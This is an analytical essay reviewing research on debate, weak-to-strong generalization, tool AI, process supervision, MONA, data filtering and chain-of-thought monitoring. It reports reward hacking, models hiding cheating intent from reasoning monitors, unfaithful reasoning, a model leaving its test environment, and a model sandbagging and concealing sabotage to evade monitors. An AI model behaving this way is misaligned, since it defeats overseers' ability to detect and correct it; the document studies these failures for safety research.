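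Debate beat consultancy on every task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, since half the consultants argue for a wrong answer, and a developer also needs to know whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone. It did when the text was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. On the hidden-text tasks, a judge who read a debate did no better than one who could read the article.

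Kenton and colleagues also let systems choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people would use them. Judges believed a consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With debate, they were slightly less likely to accept a right choice than with consultancy, but much better at rejecting a wrong one. So a developer who rewards consultants for convincing a weak judge would reinforce their mistakes, and debate would reinforce fewer of them.

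The weak results may not be final. The models had not been trained to debate, although the theory is about systems that have learned from many games. The judges had not been trained to judge either, and developers mostly tune models to answer questions directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train the debaters. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate and 56.7% with a single consultant. They were right 62.0% of the time when they heard a consultant for each side, so more than half of the improvement came from hearing both cases. Judges did equally well with one round of debate as with two, which again makes it doubtful that rebuttals helped much.

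### Why real disputes are harder

Judges in hidden-text experiments have several advantages that are missing from most real disputes, the main one being verified quotations. The judge knows that the quoted sentences are in the story, and a well-chosen one may settle the question. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can provide such evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story that supports it, and the judge couldn't tell which story was real.

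The questions were also unusually clear-cut: in both studies, every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer. Judges of fiction start with no opinion, whereas a developer asked to believe that its flagship product is dangerous has many reasons to prefer one answer. The judges also lacked only the text, and once they were shown the right passage, they could understand it about as well as the debaters did.

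The evidence may be harder to judge when one AI system accuses another of planning to deceive its developers. Some of it may resemble a quotation, such as a log entry that both sides accept as genuine. But what the entry implies may depend on thousands of other entries, or on technical knowledge the developer lacks. There may be no single decisive line, and the accused system may have written the log. The results of Kenton and colleagues fit this worry, since most of debate's advantage over an unaided judge disappeared when the judge lacked skill rather than access to the text.

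AI-assisted supervision should therefore work best where developers can settle a dispute by checking evidence, such as a failing test or a genuine record. They can do this for much of software, but for only part of what Karnofsky wanted AI systems to check, which included one another's plans and motives.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

If judges stay weak, developers might still hope that a strong system can learn what the judges intended, despite their mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studied this using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and researchers fine-tune a much larger model on those labels. They then compare the larger model with the small one, and with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels.

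The measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the copy that learned from correct labels. To take invented numbers, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{75 - 60}{90 - 60} = 0.5$$

and the student has recovered half of what bad supervision would otherwise have cost. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the mistakes did no harm.

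A student can beat its teacher because it knows a lot from pretraining. Noisy labels may be enough to indicate which task the teacher wants, and the student can do that task better in its own way. But the student can also learn to predict the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, like the human simulator in the diamond vault example. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the result depends heavily on how good the teacher is, and warns that a student trained too long will overfit to the teacher's labels. It also proves, for one kind of task and under certain assumptions, that the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

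This differs from Karnofsky's checks and balances, since no system watches another, but it bears on whether imperfect judges are good enough. Researchers need the correct labels to compute the ceiling, so they can measure PGR only on tasks where somebody already knows the answers, and have to hope that the same fraction carries over to tasks where nobody does. A weak model's mistakes may also be unlike those of people, who share biases and can be flattered.

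In 2022 Karnofsky assumed that people could adjudicate enough disputes between AI systems. The evidence up to 2024 strengthens this assumption where debaters can point to something the judge can verify. It weakens the assumption somewhat where the judge lacks skill, because debate there gave little or no advantage over judging alone. OpenAI's code critics also strengthen his claim that systems rewarded for finding problems will report real ones, though they also reported false problems and had no reason to stay silent. These experiments don't test his assumption about collusion, because the researchers assigned or trained the systems to oppose each other and gave them nothing to gain by cooperating.

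## Limited AI up to 2025: tools, short horizons and restricted training

Karnofsky proposed one kind of limited AI in 2012, ten years before he listed limited AI among his hopes. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected an AI far more intelligent than people to reshape the world around whatever goal it had, so the institute wanted a theory of which goals would be safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked such a theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called tool AI.

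### A map that doesn't drive

His example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky compared two sets of instructions:

- A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then explains the result to the user, with the likely consequences and the alternatives.
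- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

If programmers can separate a program's calculations from the final step of acting on them, they can leave that step out. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all existing software, so he expected general AI to work as a tool by default. A tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to work out how to build a safe agent. His 2022 plan for limited AI also uses safer systems to help make stronger ones safe.

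Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that the explaining step is much harder than it sounds. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, nobody may be able to check that the resulting protein folds as promised. The developer could require explanations that people understand, but then the program has to model its user and choose its words for their effect on the user's beliefs. A reader of Karnofsky's essay had suggested how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program confidently replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

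Yudkowsky also denied that tools are the natural form of software. He argued that programs that need a user's approval to act are just the ones people notice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders without anyone approving each one.

His point about explanation is the more serious of the two, because advice affects the world through the person who takes it, even if nobody ever lets the system act. If developers reward a tool for advice that people accept, they recreate the judge-pleasing system that Karnofsky later described. His condition that programmers can separate the steps is also harder to meet in a neural network, because nobody wrote the calculation. A developer can still connect the network only to a screen, but that limits only what it can do directly.

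### Why agents might outcompete tools

Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents. This is a good argument against the institute's plan, but it doesn't show that tools could compete with agents. It also depends on the assumption that the people who build agents will be defying conventional wisdom.

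The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would win on both economic value and intelligence. The economic argument starts with the time that people take to approve things. Suppose a person's review takes up a share $h$ of the time needed for each decision, and the AI's part becomes $s$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

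If human review takes half of a process's time and the AI doing the rest becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. Without the review, it would be 200 times as fast as it was originally. So the faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the human reviewer.

The person may not add much safety either. People who come to trust a tool check its answers less and lose the skill to check them. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

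Gwern's less obvious argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can learn better by choosing which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It also doesn't show how large the gap is, and Karnofsky's hope that limited systems will be useful enough depends on that. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects that "the pressure will always be there".

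### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) thought this pressure was weaker than it looked. Customers want services, such as translations, spacecraft designs or proofs, and no single service needs every ability. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task still ends once it has translated the text. Drexler imagined a growing collection of such services, including some that develop new ones. Together they could do anything a general agent could, so he saw no compelling reason to build an agent that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals.

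Drexler divided decisions by urgency. In missile defence and high-speed trading, taking the human out of the decision gives an advantage. High-level strategy usually leaves time to think, so an AI that can make excellent decisions can instead offer its users excellent options to choose from. He expected senior officials and executives to keep their authority, since giving up control would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits.

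But Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. Anyone with access to a full range of services could use them to build an agent, and he thought somebody probably would unless others prevented it. His argument therefore gives companies less reason to build dangerous agents, but people could still build them for other reasons.

The language models that followed fit neither picture well. Developers trained single models that could translate, write code and give advice, instead of the many specialised services that Drexler described. For several years these models were also much less like agents than Yudkowsky's side of the debate would have suggested, because they had learned mainly by predicting text. But Gwern noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents well. A system that has learned to predict what people write has also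 learned to predict what people with goals would do next, and a developer can turn those predictions into actions with a few lines of ordinary software.

### Five things a developer can limit

Karnofsky's examples from 2022 include several kinds of restriction besides removing the power to act. A system can be limited in one way and unrestricted in the others. Drexler's translator, for example, has broad knowledge but a narrow task.

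| What the developer limits | Example | How the limit could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Train a system only on the merits of its next step | It learns to pursue later results anyway |
| Knowledge | Leave certain subjects out of the training text | It infers the missing facts or looks them up |
| Range of skills | Train a system only to translate | Someone combines it with other narrow systems |
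| Ambition | Train a system towards a goal that it can easily satisfy | Training produces a different goal |
| What earns reward | Reward steps that a supervisor approves, not results | The supervisor approves a bad step |

Developers directly control training data and rewards, but they have much less control over how ambitious an AI is, which is also hard to check. Most of the experiments therefore concern rewards, time horizons and knowledge.

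### Rewarding the steps instead of the result

Ought, a non-profit that was building a research assistant, made the fullest early case for changing what earns reward. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) describes a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into steps they can understand and supervise the reasoning at each step. At the other, developers optimise the whole system for its final results.

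Ought argued for supervising a system's reasoning steps on commercial as well as safety grounds. For long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, the results arrive too late to train on, or never arrive, so a developer has to judge the reasoning. Ought also argued that, in the long run, supervising steps would avoid catastrophes from systems that learn to game a measure of success. If the commercial argument was right, competition would sometimes favour the safer method.

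*Thoughts on process-based supervision* disputes whether the method supervises a process. If an AI prints out each step before taking it, people can read exactly what it does. But they can't tell why it chose that step, because nobody can read the computation that produced the printout. The post calls the term "process-based supervision" an equivocation "between a plan and a hope".

That criticism is fair to anyone who thinks the method makes reasoning transparent, but short steps can still help. If an AI has to get approval every few minutes, any harmful plan must pass many inspections, and each part must look worthwhile when the overseer sees it, whereas an AI that submits one finished product after a month is inspected only once.

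OpenAI tested step-by-step feedback on school competition mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model. They used the labels to train a second model that estimates the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

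A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so ten steps at 0.99 each give about 0.90. If one of those steps drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.18, however plausible the final answer looks. The researchers compared this method with a model trained only on whether final answers were right. Such a model can learn to favour a solution in which two errors cancel out.

Each scoring model picked the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems. The model that scored steps picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the model trained on final answers for 72.4%, and a majority vote among the attempts for 69.6%. The two scoring models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, better-controlled comparison, in which feedback on steps, the safer method, also performed better.

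However, the mathematics experiments rewarded correct steps, whereas Karnofsky proposed training on a supervisor's approval. A step in a proof is correct or incorrect regardless of what the labeller thinks, so a second person can find the labeller's mistakes. For a plan to reorganise a company, there may be nothing to check the approval against until the plan has succeeded or failed. Training on approval therefore rewards a system for being convincing, even when its reasoning is wrong. The mathematics results support process-based training where steps are easy to check, but they provide little evidence about plans whose flaws a supervisor can't see.

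The experiment also tested only how to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use the step scores in reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

### How outcome-based training became standard

In early 2023, Karnofsky could still call training on the outcomes of long episodes unwieldy. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company reported that o1 solved 74% of problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

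OpenAI kept most of the method secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward, mainly for whether the final answer is right. If attempt $i$ gets reward $r_i$, the algorithm calculates

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

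and adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, each earning 1, and the rest earn 0. The right ones get about $+1.7$ and the wrong ones about $-0.6$. Every word in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including any wrong turns along the way. Nobody judges the steps.

DeepSeek first applied this to a model that had seen no human-written examples of how to reason at length. The model's success rate on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The long reasoning that such models write out is a by-product of this training.

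DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps and given up. It reported that steps are hard to define outside tidy problems, that checking whether each one is correct is difficult to automate and expensive to do by hand, and that the system being trained can learn to exploit mistakes made by the model that scores its steps. DeepSeek agreed with OpenAI's finding that step scores are useful for ranking finished answers, but thought they weren't worth the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning.

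An automatic check on a mathematical answer is safer than a human judge in one way, because the AI can't improve its score through flattery. The danger grows when the AI can change its environment. For example, an AI rewarded for software that appears to run well can earn that reward by tampering with the logs or hiding users' complaints. This risk led Karnofsky to prefer process-based training, and the method that made models much better at reasoning reintroduces it.

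Companies also gave these models more freedom to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025, argues that they did so because users wanted agents and building them made business sense. It also argues that developers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, since training for effectiveness tends to produce systems that behave more like agents. Its example is a test in which o1 got out of its test environment to fix something broken. That episode shows initiative in solving an assigned task, but it doesn't show that o1 had an unintended long-term aim.

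Gwern's economic prediction held up well, and so did his stranger prediction about intelligence. The kind of training that teaches a system to act also made o1 and DeepSeek's model better at mathematics, which requires no action in the outside world. Drexler might reply that a coding agent that finishes its task and stops is still a service. That is a reasonable defence of his main claim, but the service's safety still depends on how its developers trained it.

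### Training for one step at a time

In response, researchers looked for ways to keep using reinforcement learning without its most dangerous incentive. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Several of them had also worked on the critique of contrast-consistent search.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, training aims to maximise the return

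$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes all the later terms and adds an overseer's approval $a_t$ of the current action:

$$M_t = r_t + a_t$$

The overseer bases approval on an estimate of how useful the action will be later, without waiting to find out. The AI can therefore learn to take steps that help only in the long run, provided the overseer can see why they would.

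One experiment used a simple simulated world in which a robot pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera stops the robot once it sees a box go in. But the robot earns a reward for every box, so it can earn more by first using a box to block the camera's view. The robot learned to do this when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

To see why MONA prevents this, suppose the intended plan earns 1 in total, the plan that starts by blocking the camera earns 2, neither first move earns anything immediately, and later rewards count in full. Ordinary training credits the two first moves with 1 and 2, so the robot learns to block the camera. Now suppose the overseer gives 0.9 for pushing a box towards the hole and 0.2 for pushing one in front of the camera, which seems pointless. Under MONA only these ratings count, so the robot pushes the box towards the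 hole. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that blocking the camera is a way of cheating, as long as the overseer sees no good reason for it.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern with language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and it was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, whether the program later passed no longer affected how the model learned to write tests, so it learned to write ones that an overseer thought were good.

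These experiments are small, and their designers knew what the cheating would look like. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step cheating, because training still rewards a single answer that fools the overseer. And if overseers base their approval on how earlier plans of the same kind turned out, they may bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

The main drawback is weaker performance. An AI trained with MONA can't learn a long-term strategy from experience if its overseer doesn't see the strategy's value. For example, a brilliant chess sacrifice looks like a blunder to a weaker player, so a system trained on that player's approval won't learn it, even though playing out the game would have shown that it works. Such strategies are a large part of what developers hope to get from outcome-based training.

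A developer can reduce this drawback by choosing longer steps. If a whole answer to a mathematics problem counts as one step, the developer can train on whether it is right, much as DeepSeek did, and apply MONA only between answers. But longer steps leave more room for undetected schemes within each one. MONA should therefore compete best on jobs that divide naturally into pieces an expert can judge, and worst on long projects such as running a business, where the results reveal things nobody foresaw. A system with an unintended aim could also do the most harm on those long projects.

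### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Limiting what a model knows can require much less sacrifice. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data, instead of training the finished model to refuse questions about them. Refusals are a weak protection when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can retrain it to answer.

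Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. A filter flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

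O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the roughly 550 billion used to train each model, so a determined group with the right documents might still succeed. The models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so a developer who withholds a subject from training also has to control what the model can look up.

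This is good evidence that a limit on knowledge can survive training, which Karnofsky's hope requires. But it concerns a subject that is easy to separate from the rest of the training text, unlike Karnofsky's examples of human psychology and a system's understanding of its own situation. Nearly every novel, email and news story contains information about how people think, so a filter that removed all of it would remove most of the text, and the resulting model would be of little use to customers. A very capable model might also work out the missing facts from the remaining text, and an experiment on small models can't rule that out.

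The objection from competition is weak against filtering as long as few customers would pay for the missing knowledge. A company loses little apart from some sales to biologists if its chatbot knows nothing about making weapons, but it would lose a great deal of business if the chatbot didn't understand people.

### An AI that explains but doesn't act

The idea of tool AI returned in a more technical form in February 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio's work helped make modern neural networks possible.

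The design has two parts. The first proposes theories that could explain the available data, and gives each a probability. The second uses those theories to answer questions. If $T$ is a theory, $D$ the data, and $y$ a possible answer to question $x$, the system should report

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

so that it weighs every plausible theory instead of betting on the best one. Bengio and colleagues would use it to help scientists, and also as a guardrail that estimates whether an action proposed by another AI is likely to cause harm.

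To see why the sum matters for safety, imagine that the data leave two theories standing, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. An action has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster under the first theory and a 30% chance under the second. A system that relied on the likelier theory would report a risk of 0.1%. The Scientist AI would report

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.3 \approx 0.031$$

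or about 3%, and a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action.

This design partly answers Yudkowsky's 2012 objection. Developers would train the system to give accurate probabilities, not to get people to accept them, so it would have no direct incentive to be persuasive. Some of the old difficulty remains. Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and developers would have to find out whether it had learned to do that or something else. A prediction can also change the outcome once people hear it. And a user could turn the system into an agent by asking which action is most likely to make a company rich and connecting the answer to software that carries it out, which would restore the step that Karnofsky left out.

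Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It was still a research plan then, so nobody could compare its usefulness with that of a commercial agent. Gwern's objection applies fully to Scientist AI as a replacement for agents, because customers who want a task done will prefer a system that does it. It has better prospects as a guardrail, since a company could keep selling agents and add a check on what they do. This use fits Karnofsky's hope for checks and balances as much as his hope for limited AI, and it works only if the guardrail can analyze an action well enough to detect the harm in it.

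### Changing the incentives

The technical proposals all leave developers free to choose something more powerful. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asks governments to restrict that choice. He distinguishes autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing tasks well). He would allow systems that are highly capable but narrow, general but under constant supervision, or autonomous within a small domain. He would prevent developers from combining all three properties at or above the level of the best humans.

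Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the limits partly through hardware. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Regulation would become stricter as systems became more dangerous.

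This deals with competition more directly than anything else in this section. If an unrestricted agent exposes its owner to unlimited lawsuits and a limited tool doesn't, the tool may be more profitable even if it is less capable. This also follows Karnofsky's 2012 suggestion that people really needed measures to stop the launch of unsafe agents.

The three properties are matters of degree, and autonomy is very easy to add. A general and intelligent assistant that needs approval for every action becomes an agent when its owner turns the approvals off or clicks "yes" without reading. Computing power is easier to measure, but it is an indirect guide to danger because better training methods let developers get more ability from the same number of chips. Countries would also have to agree on limits, because a limit in one country gives developers elsewhere an advantage. Aguirre considers the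 scheme practical and says the political will is missing. He also notes that AI companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

Evidence up to 2025 supports Karnofsky's prediction that unrestricted systems would be more powerful and useful, at least for outcome-based training, which counts against limited AI. It also weakens his central assumption that restricted systems could do enough safety work first, because leading developers adopted outcome-based training as soon as it worked well. *Deep Ignorance* and MONA modestly support the assumption that limits can last through training, but *Deep Ignorance* shows this only for a subject that developers can cut out cleanly, and MONA only in small experiments. None of this work tests whether developers can make a capable system unambitious, or whether they could tell if they had.

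## 2024 to 2026: reading the reasoning that models write down

Outcome-based training weakened the hope for limited AI, but it also gave overseers a source of insight that Karnofsky's 2022 posts don't rely on. Models such as o1 write out long reasoning, called the chain of thought, which a person or another model can read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report that models about to misbehave often write remarks such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage".

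Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations. They proposed automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action or investigate. This is close to Karnofsky's basic mind-reading, but doesn't require decoding activations.

### Why hard tasks force reasoning into the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks in which information passes through the layers in one direction, so a late layer can't send its result back to an early one. The model has to write the result down and read it as part of its next input, much as a person multiplying two long numbers writes down the intermediate results.

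A simplified calculation shows when this matters. Suppose each layer performs one step, the network has $L$ layers, and a task takes $N$ steps that depend on one another. The calculation then has to pass through the text at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{L} \right\rceil - 1$$

times, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, a calculation of 1,000 steps has to pass through the text nine times. One of 80 steps doesn't have to appear there at all.

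Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. They add that people can understand this text by default, but this is an observation about current models, which learned from human writing and mostly use words in their ordinary senses, and further training could change it. The text might also contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest takes place in the activations.

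The safety argument also depends on the most dangerous actions requiring long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, because a system would have to plan ahead and avoid detection to sabotage its developer's work or copy itself elsewhere. But they leave the question open, and it becomes more pressing as people give AI systems more authority, because a system that already has permission to delete a company's records needs very little reasoning to do it.

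Models often reason in writing on easier tasks too, though they don't need to. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch some misbehaviour, but reasoning that looks harmless on an easy task is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### What the text can leave out

A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it gives are the ones that actually led to the answer. Researchers can't observe those steps directly, so they look for inconsistencies. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early tests from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a justification for it. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that models could still reach the right answer, so the models can't have depended entirely on the text.

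In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions they gave to models trained to reason at length. When a model used a hint to choose its answer, its written reasoning often didn't mention the hint.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to opposite questions. If a model answers that one river is longer than another, and in a separate conversation that the second is longer than the first, the arguments it writes can't both explain how it reached its answers. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

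These results show that the text isn't a full record of a model's thinking. They are weaker evidence against monitoring than they seem, because a model can use a hint in a single step, which is much easier to leave out than a long plan that the model can work out only in writing. Korbak and colleagues similarly criticize faithfulness tests for mostly using simple questions and not separating reasoning the model needed to write from reasoning it merely happened to write.

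Researchers call written reasoning monitorable if it shows enough for a monitor to tell whether the model is misbehaving, even if it leaves other things out. According to the survey of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits the factors that matter. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate two parts of monitorability: whether a reader can follow the text, and whether the text covers the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

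### What happens when developers penalise the reasoning

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried monitoring in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). While one model worked on programming tasks, a second read its reasoning for signs that it was cheating on the tests that determined its reward. The second model caught more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the first model's actions. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* again described reading the reasoning as potentially "far more effective" than watching actions and outputs alone.

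Baker and colleagues then used the monitor in training and penalised the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Moderate use of the penalty helped, but with too much, the model learned to keep its intention out of its written reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate.

An example with invented numbers shows why. An honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time, cheating always passes, and a pass earns 1 point. The monitor takes away 1 point whenever the reasoning reveals cheating.

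| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and doesn't say so | 1 | 1 |

Training favours silent cheating over open cheating only when the penalty applies. Honest work then scores higher than open cheating, but silent cheating scores higher than both. The result depends on whether the model ever happens to cheat silently, which becomes more likely the longer training goes on.

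Karnofsky warned against training on internal states in 2022 because of the same danger. OpenAI now follows similar advice and tries to keep a model's reasoning out of the input to the automated graders used in reinforcement learning.

Companies have found that hard to do reliably. While training its Mythos model, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already suffered a similar, smaller error, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. (CoT is short for chain of thought, and Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI.)

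OpenAI discovered that it had made the same kind of mistake with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It checked whether graders gave different rewards when they could see the reasoning, and found no clear effect. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models.

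The remaining concern is about remarks too rare to show up in an average. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, that would be only 15 of every million attempts overall. A very large training run could still contain enough of them to teach the model to stop mentioning it. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that training had suppressed concerning remarks of this kind.

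In that scenario, the model would probably still reveal a harmful action while planning it, because the grader would have penalised the model only for writing about its aims. Developers would lose evidence of an unintended aim but could still catch many of the actions it led to. Karnofsky's basic mind-reading was supposed to detect the aim as well.

### How Astra became harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI thought models were unlikely to disguise their reasoning because they had so little control over it. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests that give a model a problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" in a genetics question. A model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't rewrite its reasoning to fool a monitor either. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of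 the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The study also found that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers reduced this control to less than a tenth of its previous level.

That result did not hold for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%. Astra's control over its reasoning also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found. OpenAI was still looking for the cause, but was "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning had caused it.

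Astra's reasoning also revealed less when nobody asked it to hide anything. In OpenAI's tests, Astra did a task and a monitoring model answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer or whether Astra had exploited a flaw in a programming test. The monitor saw either the reasoning, the actions, or everything. Its score is

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

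where TPR is the share of true cases it flags and TNR is the share of the others it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that catches 90% of true cases and clears 80% of the rest scores 0.72.

A monitor that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When the models' chains of thought were equally long, the gap largely closed in several tests. It remained in two others because a planted influence shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning justified them on seemingly independent grounds, much as in Turpin's experiments. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

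OpenAI then instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes concealed sabotage, but a monitor designed for the sabotage task, with access to Astra's reasoning and actions, caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the argument from working memory still seems to hold for Astra.

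But that argument now covers fewer tasks. Astra could still do far more than earlier models when OpenAI stopped it from writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A monitor may have nothing to read when a model does a task it can manage this way.

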